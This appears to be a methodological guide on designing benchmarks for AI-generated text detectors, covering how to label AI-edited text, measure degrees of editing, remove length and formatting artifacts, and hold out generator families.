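The summary table in the original paper lists Fast-DetectGPT at 0.80 on polishing and 0.72 on expansion. The paper's detailed results for each generator show the reverse, and the rerun for expansion agrees with them, so the two columns in the summary table are evidently swapped. Anyone who copied the summary would wrongly conclude that polishing is easier to detect than expansion.

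On this test, Fast-DetectGPT's original score was excellent at recognising generated news and no better than guessing on rewritten news. Its average over the four tasks is 0.73, which misleadingly suggests a mediocre detector. The average also depends on how many texts of each kind the builder included. If nine in ten AI texts were generated and the rest rewritten, with the same human texts for comparison, the ROC AUC would be 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.92. With the proportions reversed, it would be 0.50.

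An average can also hide a change in ranking. In the rerun, the detector ReMoDetect scored 0.91 to ImBD's 0.87 on rewriting, but 0.88 to ImBD's 0.97 on polishing. A journal worried about wholesale rewriting and a school worried about polishing would choose different detectors. ImBD had an advantage on polishing because its training pairs were all polished texts, so its result on rewriting is better evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar kind of revision. That result also depends on the domain, since ImBD's ROC AUC on rewritten biomedical answers was only 0.62 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that ROC AUC is meaningful only when reported for each task.

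The rerun is good evidence that the original code worked, since the figures for ImBD agree almost exactly. The drop in Fast-DetectGPT's polishing score comes mostly from a single figure, 0.55 for DeepSeek where Chen and colleagues reported 0.82. All the other DeepSeek figures for that detector agree to within 0.001, so a slip in one run is more likely than a real difference. The rerun used the original texts, so it doesn't show whether the results would hold for new ones. It also left out GPT-4o's rewrites of the SQuAD passages. Chen and colleagues had not released them, so nobody outside the team could check those results. Benchmark builders should publish the revised texts along with the prompts.

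### Two readings of a light edit

Text that a model has lightly edited has no obvious label. If a researcher writes an abstract and a model improves the English, the abstract could count as AI text, because the model chose some of the words, or as human text with assistance, because a person did the research and wrote the draft. If a detector flags the abstract, the result is a true positive under the first label and a false positive under the second.

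*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 of them from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. Gemini 3 Flash refined each abstract without the article, refined it with the full article for reference, and wrote a new abstract from the article without seeing the original. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero then scored the originals and all three versions with a threshold of 0.5.

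Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the older original abstracts. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the older abstracts that Gemini had refined without being given the article, and GPTZero flagged 37.6%. The paper reports these flags as detection rates in one table and as "false-positive risk" in another.

The choice of reading also changes how the two detectors compare. Suppose a benchmark contains the 306 older originals, their refined versions and the new abstracts, leaving out the versions for which Gemini had both texts. The published rates imply these results:

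| What a refined abstract counts as | Pangram TPR | Pangram FPR | GPTZero TPR | GPTZero FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text | 80.9% | 0% | 60.9% | 0% |
| Human text with assistance | 97.4% | 32.2% | 84.3% | 18.8% |

Both rows use the same detectors and scores, and differ only in how they label refined abstracts. If refined abstracts count as AI text, Pangram is clearly better because it catches more AI text and neither detector wrongly flags human text. If they count as human, Pangram still catches more AI-written abstracts, but it also wrongly flags many more of the abstracts that count as human, so a cautious editor might prefer GPTZero.

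Pangram's scores separated the refined abstracts from the older originals with a ROC AUC of 0.98, so it detects the model's influence on the wording. Raising the threshold moderately doesn't make it flag only wholly AI-written abstracts. On the abstracts from 2023–2025, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the share of refined versions flagged only from 80.1% to 79.8%.

The paper describes the refined versions as a stand-in for editing that journal guidelines allow, which is debatable because the prompt was so open. An author who asks a model only to correct grammar might be flagged much less often, but the study didn't test this. A benchmark for how detectors treat permitted editing should use edits that the guidelines permit.

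### Adding more classes

A benchmark can add a third label, usually "AI-edited", between "human-written" and "AI-generated". But a user who has to act on the result still needs to decide what the middle label means. *SnapJudge* counted Pangram's "mixed" verdicts as AI, and the same choice raised false positives in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*.

"Mixed" is also ambiguous. It could describe an essay with one AI-generated paragraph and four human-written ones, or an essay in which a model edited every sentence. A benchmark needs a separate category for each, since a detector may be good at detecting one and bad at detecting the other.

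*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) uses four classes, based on who created the text and who edited it. This separates a human draft that a model edited from a model's draft that a person edited. The two might contain similar proportions of human and AI wording, but a university would probably treat them very differently. But a benchmark with these classes needs enough texts of each class in every domain and for every generator, and its builder has to know each text's history.

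### Degrees of polishing in APT-Eval

Even with more classes, a text with two corrected commas can get the same label as one with half its words replaced. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) covers this range with a dataset called APT-Eval. It starts from 300 human texts, 50 each from blogs, emails, news, game reviews, paper abstracts and speeches. Five models polished each text in 11 ways. Four prompts specified a degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven specified a share of the words to change, from 1% to 75%. After filtering, 14,413 polished texts remained. Because they all derive from the same 300 originals, they provide less independent evidence than 14,413 unrelated texts would.

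Most of the 12 detectors barely distinguished light polishing from heavy. A RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the request was to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when the request was to change 75%.

Light polishing also raised the number of flags. GLTR, an older zero-shot detector, flagged 26.9% of the texts in which GPT-4o had been told to change 1% of the words. This is about four times the 6.83% FPR that the paper reports for the untouched originals, but that FPR may be too low. It can't be the share of the 300 human texts that were flagged, because 6.83% of 300 is 20.5, which isn't a whole number. It does equal 41 out of 600, the combined number of human and AI texts that Saha and Feizi used to set the thresholds. If GLTR flagged 41 of the 300 human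 texts, its FPR was 13.7% and the increase was twofold.

The thresholds also matter for the commercial detectors. Saha and Feizi chose the ones that best separated untouched human texts from fully AI-generated ones, 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero. At these thresholds, Pangram flagged 42.6% and GPTZero 64.7% of texts with extremely minor polishing by Llama 2, the oldest of the five models. At a threshold of 0.01, almost any trace of AI is enough to flag a text, so these rates are a poor guide to how the products behave at their vendors' settings.

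### Measuring how much a text has changed

A model asked for "minor" polishing may make larger changes. Benchmark builders can measure the change by comparing the revised text with its source, but the common measures often give conflicting results.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Embedding distance is meant to compare meaning. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and the similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction.

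Word-level edit distance can be a poor measure of how much a revision changes meaning. In the nine-word sentence "Nobody could say when the bridge will open again", replacing "when" with "whether" gives an edit distance of only 1/9, or 0.11, but the bridge may now never reopen. Rewriting the original as "No reopening date has been announced" gives an edit distance of 1, because the two sentences share no words, yet the meaning is nearly the same. The second revision has nine times the edit distance of the first, although it changes the meaning less.

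The averages in APT-Eval show the same disagreement on a large scale:

| Requested polishing | GPT-4o, embedding similarity | GPT-4o, edit distance | Llama 3.1 70B, embedding similarity | Llama 3.1 70B, edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely minor | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Minor | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Slightly major | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Major | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

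GPT-4o's edit distance more than quadrupled from the lightest polishing to the heaviest, while its embedding similarity fell by only 0.05. Judged by similarity alone, the heaviest polishing could look light. The same request also produced different amounts of change in different models. GPT-4o changed more than Llama when asked for extremely minor polishing and less when asked for major polishing. When asked to change 75% of the words, GPT-4o had an average edit distance of 0.38. A benchmark should therefore record the measured change for every text rather than rely on the wording of the request.

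Filtering by similarity can bias a benchmark. To preserve meaning, Saha and Feizi discarded polished texts whose similarity to the original was below 0.85. Of 1,500 possible texts at each level, 1,383 remained for extremely minor polishing and 1,184 for major polishing. The filter probably removed many of the most heavily changed texts. If so, the "major" group is milder than its name suggests, which could hide some of the difference between light and heavy polishing.

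### EditLens and a continuous score

If the amount of change can be measured, a detector can be trained to predict it. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) computed how similar each AI-edited text was to its human original, checked with human annotators that these scores matched people's impressions, and trained a model to predict the score from the edited text alone. According to a summary of *EditLens*, they measured similarity using the cosine distance between embeddings and a count of matching short word sequences that also gives credit for near matches. Three of the four researchers also worked on papers about Pangram.

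A model can estimate how much a text has changed without seeing the original, because AI editing leaves recognisable patterns. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. The more of a text a model has edited, the more of these patterns the text is likely to contain.

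A continuous score can be turned back into classes with cut-offs. For one version of EditLens, Thai and colleagues classified texts scoring below 0.16 as human, those from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and those above 0.63 as AI-generated. These cut-offs are a choice, and they put texts scoring 0.17 and 0.62 in the same class but a text scoring 0.15 in a different one. The reported F1 is 94.7% with two classes and 90.4% with three. F1 combines the share of a class that the detector finds with the share of its verdicts for that class that are correct, and reaches 100% only if both do.

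Detectors may not need to be trained specifically on degrees of editing. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* found that the scores of a very simple classifier on a language model's internal activations also rose with the amount of editing. So the weak results in APT-Eval are due to the detectors that Saha and Feizi tested, not to a lack of evidence in the texts.

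### Marking individual words

A single score for a whole text can't show which parts a model changed. In *MIXDETECT*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to mark individual words. To make the labels, they aligned each AI-edited text with its human source and scored every word in the edited version. A word kept from the source gets 0, and a word with no counterpart there gets 1. A replacement gets 1 minus the similarity between its meaning in context and that of the word it replaced, so a close synonym scores low.

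The detector predicts two things for each word: whether AI editing affected it, and how strong the edit was if so. Averaged over a text, these give the scope $Q$, which is the share of words affected, and the intensity $M$, which is the average strength of the edits to those words. The overall amount of editing is

$$S = QM$$

Suppose a model replaces 50 words in a 100-word paragraph with close synonyms, each with a strength of 0.2. Then $Q$ is 0.5, $M$ is 0.2 and $S$ is 0.1. If the model instead only adds a new sentence that makes up a tenth of the final text, $Q$ is 0.1, $M$ is 1 and $S$ is again 0.1. An editor might accept the synonyms but object to the new sentence, and $S$ alone can't be used to distinguish the two edits.

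On the EditLens test set, MixDetect ranked edited words above unedited ones with a ROC AUC of 0.885. On APT-Eval, the average $S$ rose from 0.085 for extremely minor polishing to 0.317 for major polishing, mostly because the scope grew while the intensity stayed about the same. With the writing assistant Grammarly, the "Fix any mistakes" command hardly changed the scores, requests for more detail or description increased the scope most, and "Paraphrase it" had a relatively large effect on intensity.

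A version of MixDetect trained partly on fully AI-generated texts also did well with three classes. Its F1, averaged over the classes, was 0.916, compared with 0.881 for a version of EditLens on the same texts. On emails, a domain absent from the training data, MixDetect's score fell to 0.865 and EditLens's to 0.674. Bao, Ren and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, so an independent test would be useful, but EditLens's drop is a reason to test any measure of editing on unfamiliar domains.

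Detectors of AI revision also need to be tested on text revised by people, because Park and colleagues showed that human editing shifts detector scores too. Bao, Ren and colleagues compared first and second drafts of 86 essays that people had revised without AI, and the average $S$ was 0.011 for both drafts. AI-edited versions of the same essays averaged 0.594. This suggests that $S$ responds to AI editing rather than to revision in general, but 0.594 is nearly twice the average for major polishing in APT-Eval, so the AI may have changed the essays much more than the human writers did. A fairer test would match the human and AI revisions on edit distance.

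Word labels don't capture deletions. If a model removes "Nobody could say when it will open again" from the bridge story and changes nothing else, every remaining word counts as kept and the text scores 0, even though half the news is gone. Builders who care about shortening or summarising need to record deletions separately.

### Choosing labels from the policy

Dycke and colleagues observe that the definitions in existing datasets often have little to do with real needs. The remedy is to begin with the policy that the detector will help to enforce. If the policy forbids a kind of revision, texts revised that way count as AI text. If it permits the revision, they count as human text, and every flag on them is a false positive. If the policy doesn't mention it, the builder should keep those texts out of the main TPR and FPR and report how often the detector flags them. Three common policies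 lead to different labels:

| Policy | Polished | Rewritten | Expanded | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exam that forbids all AI help | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| A journal that permits AI only for correcting language | Human | AI | AI | AI |
| A course that permits AI to revise a student's own draft but not to add content | Human | Human | AI | AI |

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 abstracts, of which 700 are untouched, 250 are AI-refined and 50 are AI-written, and Pangram flags them at the rates found for the 2013–2015 abstracts. It would flag about 161 refined abstracts, 49 AI-written ones and none of the untouched ones. All 210 flags are correct if the journal bans all AI help, but 161 of them (77%) are false positives if it permits this kind of refining.

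Some policies need more than two labels. A publisher that wants to track how much its authors rely on AI should label each text with its degree of AI editing, and judge detectors by how closely their scores follow the measured change. An editor who wants to know which sentences to ask an author about needs labels for individual words or sentences. None of these labels work for a policy about whose ideas a text contains, because they all describe the wording, and a model can rephrase an argument that is entirely a student's own.

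Policies on AI use change, so a benchmark builder should store each revised text with its source, prompt, generator and measured change, and assign the label last. A university that permits AI polishing one year and bans it the next can then relabel the polished texts and recalculate every rate from the detector scores it already has.

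## Removing clues unrelated to authorship

Once every text has a label, a detector can score well by using any difference between the two classes, including one that the builder created by accident. Length is the simplest case. Suppose the human texts in a benchmark average 380 tokens with a standard deviation of 150, and the AI texts average 186 with a standard deviation of 100, both roughly normal. A program that ignores the words and gives shorter texts higher scores will have a ROC AUC of

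$$\Phi\left(\frac{380-186}{\sqrt{150^2+100^2}}\right)=\Phi(1.08)\approx 0.86$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The numerator is the average difference in length between a random human text and a random AI text, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that difference, so the result is the probability that the AI text is shorter. Flagging every text under 250 tokens would catch 74% of the AI texts and wrongly flag 19% of the human ones.

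Real datasets also have length gaps between human and AI texts, though not always in the same direction. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024) gives average lengths for many public datasets. In M4, human texts average 3,162 characters and AI texts 1,588. In HC3, which contains human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, the averages are 681 and 1,011. A program that labels short texts as AI-generated would look useful on M4 and do worse than guessing on HC3.

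### How the clues get in

Most misleading clues come from collecting human and AI texts in different ways. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examined scientific abstracts in M4 and in the data for SemEval-2024, a public competition. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with lines typically 76 characters long, while the AI abstracts had no line breaks. Every human abstract contained a double space, but only about 2% of the AI abstracts did. Checking for a double space classifies the SemEval abstracts with 99% accuracy.

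Chatbots also add phrases around the text they were asked to write. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (Dingfelder and Riess, 2025) searched the DetectRL benchmark for refusals, repeated instructions and openings such as "Here is". The search patterns matched 98.5% of the texts by Claude, 30% of those by PaLM, 14% of those by Llama 2 and 2% of those by ChatGPT, although some matches were false alarms. A detector trained on these texts could do best on Claude by recognizing these phrases instead of Claude's prose.

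Human and AI texts can also differ in their endings and topics. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) limited one model's answers to 150 tokens, so longer answers would stop mid-sentence. *TextMachina* (Sarvazyan, González and Franco-Salvador, 2024), which presents a tool for building such datasets, describes a case where the human reviews are all about hotels and the AI reviews are about cars and books.

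Cleaning a dataset can create new clues. *CrisisFake* removed user mentions that appeared only in AI posts, which left a bare retweet marker in 10.8% of AI texts and no human ones. Placeholders for user names appeared in 42.8% of ordinary human posts and 6.1% of ordinary AI posts. A detector that only checked whether a placeholder was missing would get a ROC AUC of 0.5 + (0.428 − 0.061)/2 = 0.68. A calibrated version of the detector OSM-Det reached 0.817 on this benchmark, and the paper warns that this score alone doesn't show that the detector recognised authorship.

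### Pairing texts and matching length

The first remedy is to generate each AI text from a human text in the benchmark, so that both classes cover the same topics. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, did this for the PAN competition. They had GPT-4 Turbo summarise 1,359 news articles from 2021, then had other models write new articles from the summaries. If a model instead continues the opening of a human text, both versions have to include the opening or both omit it.

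Pairing makes the benchmark less realistic. The PAN prompts specified the key points, audience, political stance and dateline of the original article. People who ask a chatbot for an article rarely supply all that, so what they get may look less like a journalist's work than the benchmark's AI texts do.

The builder can then match length in three ways. The first is to ask the model for a particular length, as *ARB* does by assigning each human text to a length band before generation. This discards no texts, but models don't always produce the requested length.

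The builder can also discard texts until the two length distributions match. In the opening example, this would leave only about 42% of each class, mostly the shorter human texts and the longer AI ones. Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its word count and lost 1% of their HC3 pairs. That loss is surprisingly small, since Gritsai and colleagues found a median length in HC3 of 1,012 characters for ChatGPT's answers and 422 for human answers. The procedure probably paired answers to different questions or reused some AI answers, and either would weaken another control.

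The third way is to trim the texts. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) cuts both texts in a pair to the length of the shorter one. But only the longer text loses its ending, so if human texts are usually longer, more of them will stop mid-sentence. Cutting both texts at the end of a sentence avoids this. Before trimming, the study excluded short human texts, which left 143 pairs from SQuAD instead of the 500 it drew from other datasets.

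Matching is rarely perfect. After Bevendorff and colleagues trimmed their texts, picking the AI text in each pair by length alone still gave a ROC AUC of 0.60. A single length adjustment may also fail for some generators, because typical lengths vary between generators, as they do in RAID.

### Normalising characters and line breaks

Normalising text means converting curly quotation marks, dashes, repeated spaces and line breaks to one standard form. It often also means removing Markdown, the symbols that chatbots use for headings and bold type. *LLMTrace* (2025) strips Markdown from its texts, and MIRAGE removes line breaks. The builder has to apply the same steps to human and AI texts. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* lists its cleaning steps, such as standardising punctuation, only for human texts. If a builder skips such a step for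 the AI texts, a detector can use the resulting difference to separate the two classes.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy measured how training on normalised text affects a detector's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. A RoBERTa detector trained on raw abstracts scored at least 0.995 on new abstracts from the same dataset. On four datasets without the line-break clue it scored 0.333, the same as a program that gives every text the same label. Training on normalised text raised this to 0.652. It also lowered the score on the original datasets by 0.225, though much of that lost score had reflected layout.

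A second detector, DeBERTa, scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the raw abstracts because its tokenizer discards line breaks. Without normalisation, the benchmark would have ranked RoBERTa far above DeBERTa largely because their tokenizers differ.

Removing formatting can also remove real evidence of AI authorship. In *SurfacePrint*, Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 97 features of punctuation, spacing and markup. Its ROC AUC averaged 0.983 over 17 models, and 0.889 after they removed all spaces and line breaks. Some of this performance could come from how the human texts had been processed. But with spacing removed, the average AUC for five open model families rose from 0.771 before chat training to 0.917 after it. The human texts were the same in both tests, so their processing can't explain the rise.

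A school that receives word-processor files may see a chatbot's headings and bold type, so a benchmark with normalised formatting would understate how well a detector could do at that school. On a site where people type into a plain text box, much of that formatting is lost. It makes sense to release the original and normalised versions of every text and report results on each.

### Removing failed outputs and duplicates

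Benchmark designers need to remove refusals, empty outputs and error messages, along with the human texts paired with them. Failures cluster, so removing them can skew the remaining sample. In DetectRL, PaLM refused 396 of 700 creative writing requests under one prompting method, so removing the refusals leaves 304 texts, probably on milder subjects.

Leftover phrases need more care because the rest of the text is usable. Dingfelder and Riess deleted them with search patterns, which sometimes removed too little or too much. They looked for remaining phrases with a detector trained on the contaminated texts, and for damaged texts by comparing each text's length with that of its human counterpart. They then had GPT-4.1 mini clean the problem cases again. This saves labour, but a second model may alter the wording, so benchmark builders should check that it has only deleted words.

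Duplicates make a dataset look larger than it is. M4 stores each human abstract about five times, once per generator, so only about 3,000 of its 15,000 human abstracts are distinct. A detector that falsely flags 1% of the 15,000 has therefore made about 30 separate mistakes, not 150. Removing the copies leaves far fewer human than AI texts. Sarvazyan and colleagues also remove texts that appear in both classes, such as identical short replies. This eliminates contradictory labels, but it makes the test slightly easier because no detector could get those cases right.

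### Splitting by source text

If a benchmark includes training texts, an original and all its AI versions belong together in either the training set or the test set. Bevendorff and colleagues released 1,087 articles with their AI versions for training and kept 272 for testing. Baidya and colleagues instead divided individual answers at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. With a random split like this, the other answer to the same question as a test answer is in the training set about 80% of the time.

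The leak can raise or lower scores. If a detector memorises that a text about Mill Lane bridge was human, it will tend to miss the AI-polished version in the test set. If the training set instead holds four AI versions of the story, the detector will tend to catch a fifth, but also to flag the human original.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that keeping near-duplicates in the same split lowered macro-F1 by only about 0.005, but their AI texts were all written from scratch. The effect could be larger for revised text, because a lightly polished text shares most of its words with its source. Splitting by source has little downside, though the test set then covers fewer source texts than a random split of the same size would.

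### The review by Gritsai and colleagues

Gritsai and colleagues asked whether high detector scores reflect good detectors or poor datasets. They examined 15 collections, or 18 datasets counting language versions separately. Seven came from competitions, including SemEval-2024 and PAN, and eight from research papers, including HC3, M4, MAGE and OutFox. From each dataset they sampled 1,000 texts and applied four kinds of check:

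| Check | What they compared |
|---|---|
| Detector scores | The F1 of a trained detector and two zero-shot ones |
| Intrinsic dimension | An estimate of how many independent directions a text's embeddings vary in, for human and AI texts |
| Synonyms | How far embeddings move when synonyms replace about 70% of the words |
| Sentence order | How far embeddings move after shuffling about 70% of the sentences |

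The paper argues that human and AI texts in a good dataset should give similar results on the last three measures. It concludes that every dataset failed at least one check and that none allows a reliable estimate of detector quality. But the paper sets no pass mark for these measures, so whether a dataset failed is a matter of judgement.

It is also doubtful that the measures track what matters. For intrinsic dimension, the summary score is

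$$\left|D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,m)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m\,\|\,h)\right|$$

where $h$ and $m$ are the distributions for human and AI texts and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. A low score is supposed to mean that the classes are nearly indistinguishable. But for two normal distributions with equal spread, the two divergences are equal and the score is zero, however far apart the averages are. In OutFox, the average dimension was 8.96 for human texts and 11.48 for AI texts, and the score was 0.025. In GhostBuster, the averages were almost equal, at 9.84 and 9.76, yet the score was worse, at 0.053.

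The shuffling measure doesn't work on texts with only one sentence. The Russian dataset RuATD had by far the worst result on this measure, but half its texts are shorter than about 100 characters. None of the last three checks directly tests for line breaks or leftover phrases. The trained detector was a multilingual relative of DeBERTa, so it probably couldn't detect line breaks either. Gritsai and colleagues say that poor detector performance is ambiguous evidence about a dataset.

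Voznyuk and Grabovoy, two of the four researchers behind that review, took a more direct approach in 2026. They gave a simple classifier 27 features, such as word length and punctuation rates, but no actual words. These are four of their ten datasets:

| Dataset | Layout only, ROC AUC | Length only, ROC AUC | 27 features, macro-F1 | 27 features after normalising, macro-F1 | Word frequencies, macro-F1 |
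|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 abstracts | 0.997 | 0.503 | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.880 |
| M4 peer reviews | 0.822 | 0.780 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.998 |
| IDMGSP introductions | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.961 |
| CHEAT abstracts | 0.519 | 0.669 | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.992 |

Based on this audit, the SemEval abstracts need normalising and the peer reviews need length matching. CHEAT has almost no layout clue, and the paper attributes the remaining separation between its AI and human texts to a real difference in style, since they differ in average word length.

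A detector doesn't necessarily use every clue in the data. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed only the layout of AI abstracts, one public detector's average score fell by 0.20 to 0.27 more than it did under a control change, while the average score from another, RADAR, barely changed. The 27-feature score also didn't predict which datasets would produce detectors that fail on other data, though ten datasets are too few to settle the question.

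### Auditing a finished dataset

An audit should keep different clues apart. The baseline in *SV-Detect* (2026) combines dashes and Markdown with words such as "Moreover" and "utilizing", so a high score could reflect either formatting or style. Three separate baselines are more useful, each run on every cell:

1. **Length only.** Rank texts by their number of tokens. If the ROC AUC is below 0.5, subtract it from 1, since a detector could learn either direction.
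2. **Punctuation only.** Delete all letters and digits, count the remaining marks, spaces and line breaks per 1,000 characters of the original text, and train a logistic regression on the counts.
3. **Topic words only.** Keep nouns and names, and train a logistic regression on their frequencies.

The second and third need training and test texts split by source. With 500 texts in each class, random guessing will usually give a ROC AUC between 0.46 and 0.54, so a result of 0.60 is worth investigating. It is cheaper to run the audit on a pilot sample before paying for the full set of AI texts.

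If the length baseline succeeds, the builder should match lengths again or compare detectors within narrow length bands. If the topic-word baseline succeeds, the words with the largest weights show why. Place names and dates suggest that the sources are unbalanced, while "tapestry" and "landscape" may be nouns that a model uses unusually often, and therefore legitimate evidence. The same ambiguity affects baselines that use all words. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple word-frequency classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.963 in the following year's competition, while Binoculars had 0.827. The classifier may have learned how models write, or it may have learned features of the nineteenth-century novels that supplied most of the human texts.

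The builder has to find out where a punctuation clue comes from. Suppose a set of 500 human and 500 AI essays gives a punctuation baseline of 0.94, and curly quotation marks appear in 88% of the human essays and 4% of the AI ones. The students used a word processor that curls quotation marks automatically, so the clue reflects their software. After the builder converts every quotation mark to the straight form, the baseline falls to 0.66. It stays above chance mostly because the AI essays use more dashes, which the builder should keep because they are a habit of the models. If a detector's ROC AUC falls from 0.97 to 0.90 after the conversion, the builder should publish 0.90 as the main result, alongside the baseline of 0.66.

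## Choosing the language models and holding some out

Even without misleading clues, a benchmark can overstate the accuracy of a detector that was trained on text from the same language models. New models appear every few months, so a detector in use will soon encounter text from models its developers didn't have. To measure how well it handles such text, a benchmark needs to include some models that are new to the detector, and a model can be new in several ways.

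### Five kinds of unseen generator

Suppose a detector trained only on text from the chat version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, at its default settings. These test generators would all be new to it, listed roughly from the least to the most demanding:

| What changes | Example of a test generator |
|---|---|
| Size | Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters |
| Version | A later Qwen release |
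| Family | The chat version of Llama 3.1 |
| Stage of training | The base version of Qwen2.5, before its developers trained it to follow instructions |
| Sampling settings | The same chat model with a penalty on repeated words |

This order is a judgement based on separate studies, since none tested all five changes on the same detectors. Some of the evidence on size and version comes from Baidya and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on one model's answers and tested them on another's. A classifier trained on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a ROC AUC of 0.941 on the 1.5-billion-parameter one. A classifier trained on Llama 2 had 0.992 on Llama 2 but only 0.818 on Llama 3.1. One trained on TinyLlama, a small model from other developers, did slightly better on Llama 3.1, at 0.844. These figures are rough, with only 200 answers per model, but they suggest that two models with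 the same family name can write quite differently. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* similarly found that detectors for GPT models transferred well within clusters of models that wrote alike.

*LLMTrace* is evidence against the order. When it removed a whole model family from a detector's training data, F1 on that family fell by less than 1.5 points. Across 14 families, a generator's size affected the difficulty of detecting its text more than its family did. The detector had trained on a wide mix of models, which may be why F1 fell so little on a new family.

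One of the model families that *LLMTrace* held out was DeepSeek, but its test generator for that family was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on its own model's output. If Qwen texts stayed in the training set, the detector was trained on text from a closely related model. Benchmark builders should therefore record which model's weights each generator started from and which models' output it was trained on, and treat closely related models as one family.

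The most useful test depends on which models a detector will face, and it isn't always the most demanding one. Students mostly use chat products at their default settings, so a benchmark for schools should concentrate on new versions and new families. A website that fights spam may face open models with unusual settings, so its benchmark should include those too. With a budget of 4,000 AI texts, a school's benchmark could use 500 from each of eight generators, with two versions from each of four families. The number of distinct families matters more than the number of models when testing whether a detector transfers to new ones.

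### Leaving out one family at a time

Leave-one-family-out testing measures how well a detector handles a new family. The builder trains the detector once on all the families and then once more for each family, with that family missing. This is the design for four families, with invented ROC AUCs:

| Families in training | GPT texts | Claude texts | Gemini texts | Llama texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
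| All four | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Claude, Gemini, Llama | 0.95 (held out) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT, Gemini, Llama | 0.98 | 0.84 (held out) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT, Claude, Llama | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 (held out) | 0.99 |
| GPT, Claude, Gemini | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 (held out) |

The difference between a family's held-out result and the top row shows how much worse the detector does when it has not seen that family. The difference is 0.13 for Claude and 0.02 or 0.03 for the others, so reporting only the average, 0.05, would hide the large drop for Claude.

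Each training run should use the same number of AI texts, or a drop in performance could come from having less training data. If the full run has 1,000 texts from each of four families, a run that leaves one out needs about 1,333 from each of the other three. Theוheld-out family must also stay out of every later adjustment, including the choice of threshold. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector improved substantially on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 after its developers gave it 25 examples from each. This is a practical way to update a detector, but the later results on those two models don't measure how well it handles unseen ones.

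This design doesn't test detectors on new versions of a known model family. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) trained one detector per family, aiming to better detect text from that family's later models. Checking whether this works requires training a detector on text from a family's older models and testing it on text from the newest.

The test set for each held-out generator also needs human texts. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* tested its classifiers on 1,049 texts from DeepSeek V3.2, 761 from GPT-5.2 and 228 from Gemini 3 Pro, and found that miss rates varied widely. The set contained no human texts, so a detector that labeled every text AI-generated would have had a perfect score.

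### Separating a new generator from a new domain

When a detector does badly on Claude's essays after training on GPT's news articles, the cause could be Claude, essays or the combination. The builder can find out by keeping the test texts fixed and changing only the training set. In this invented example, the test set always consists of Claude's essays and human essays:

| Training set | ROC AUC on Claude's essays |
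|---|---|
| All families and all domains | 0.97 |
| No texts by Claude | 0.93 |
| No essays, human or AI | 0.89 |
| No texts by Claude and no essays | 0.77 |

Leaving the model family out of training lowers the score by 0.04, and leaving the domain out lowers it by 0.08. Leaving out both lowers it by 0.20, which is 0.08 more than the sum of the two separate drops. A builder who ran only the first and last rows would see the drop of 0.20 but couldn't tell whether to collect more essays or more text by Claude.

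*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) follows this plan with ten domains and seven model families. It leaves out each family, then each domain, then each of the 70 domain-family pairs. This requires many training runs, but its classifiers take little compute to train. A builder of a large neural detector could run the four rows above for only the two or three pairs that matter most to the intended users.

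Many papers change the generator and the domain at the same time. *READER* (2026) tested detectors on generators absent from its training data, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data also contained no essays, which were one of the test domains, so we can't tell from the essay results which change made detection worse.

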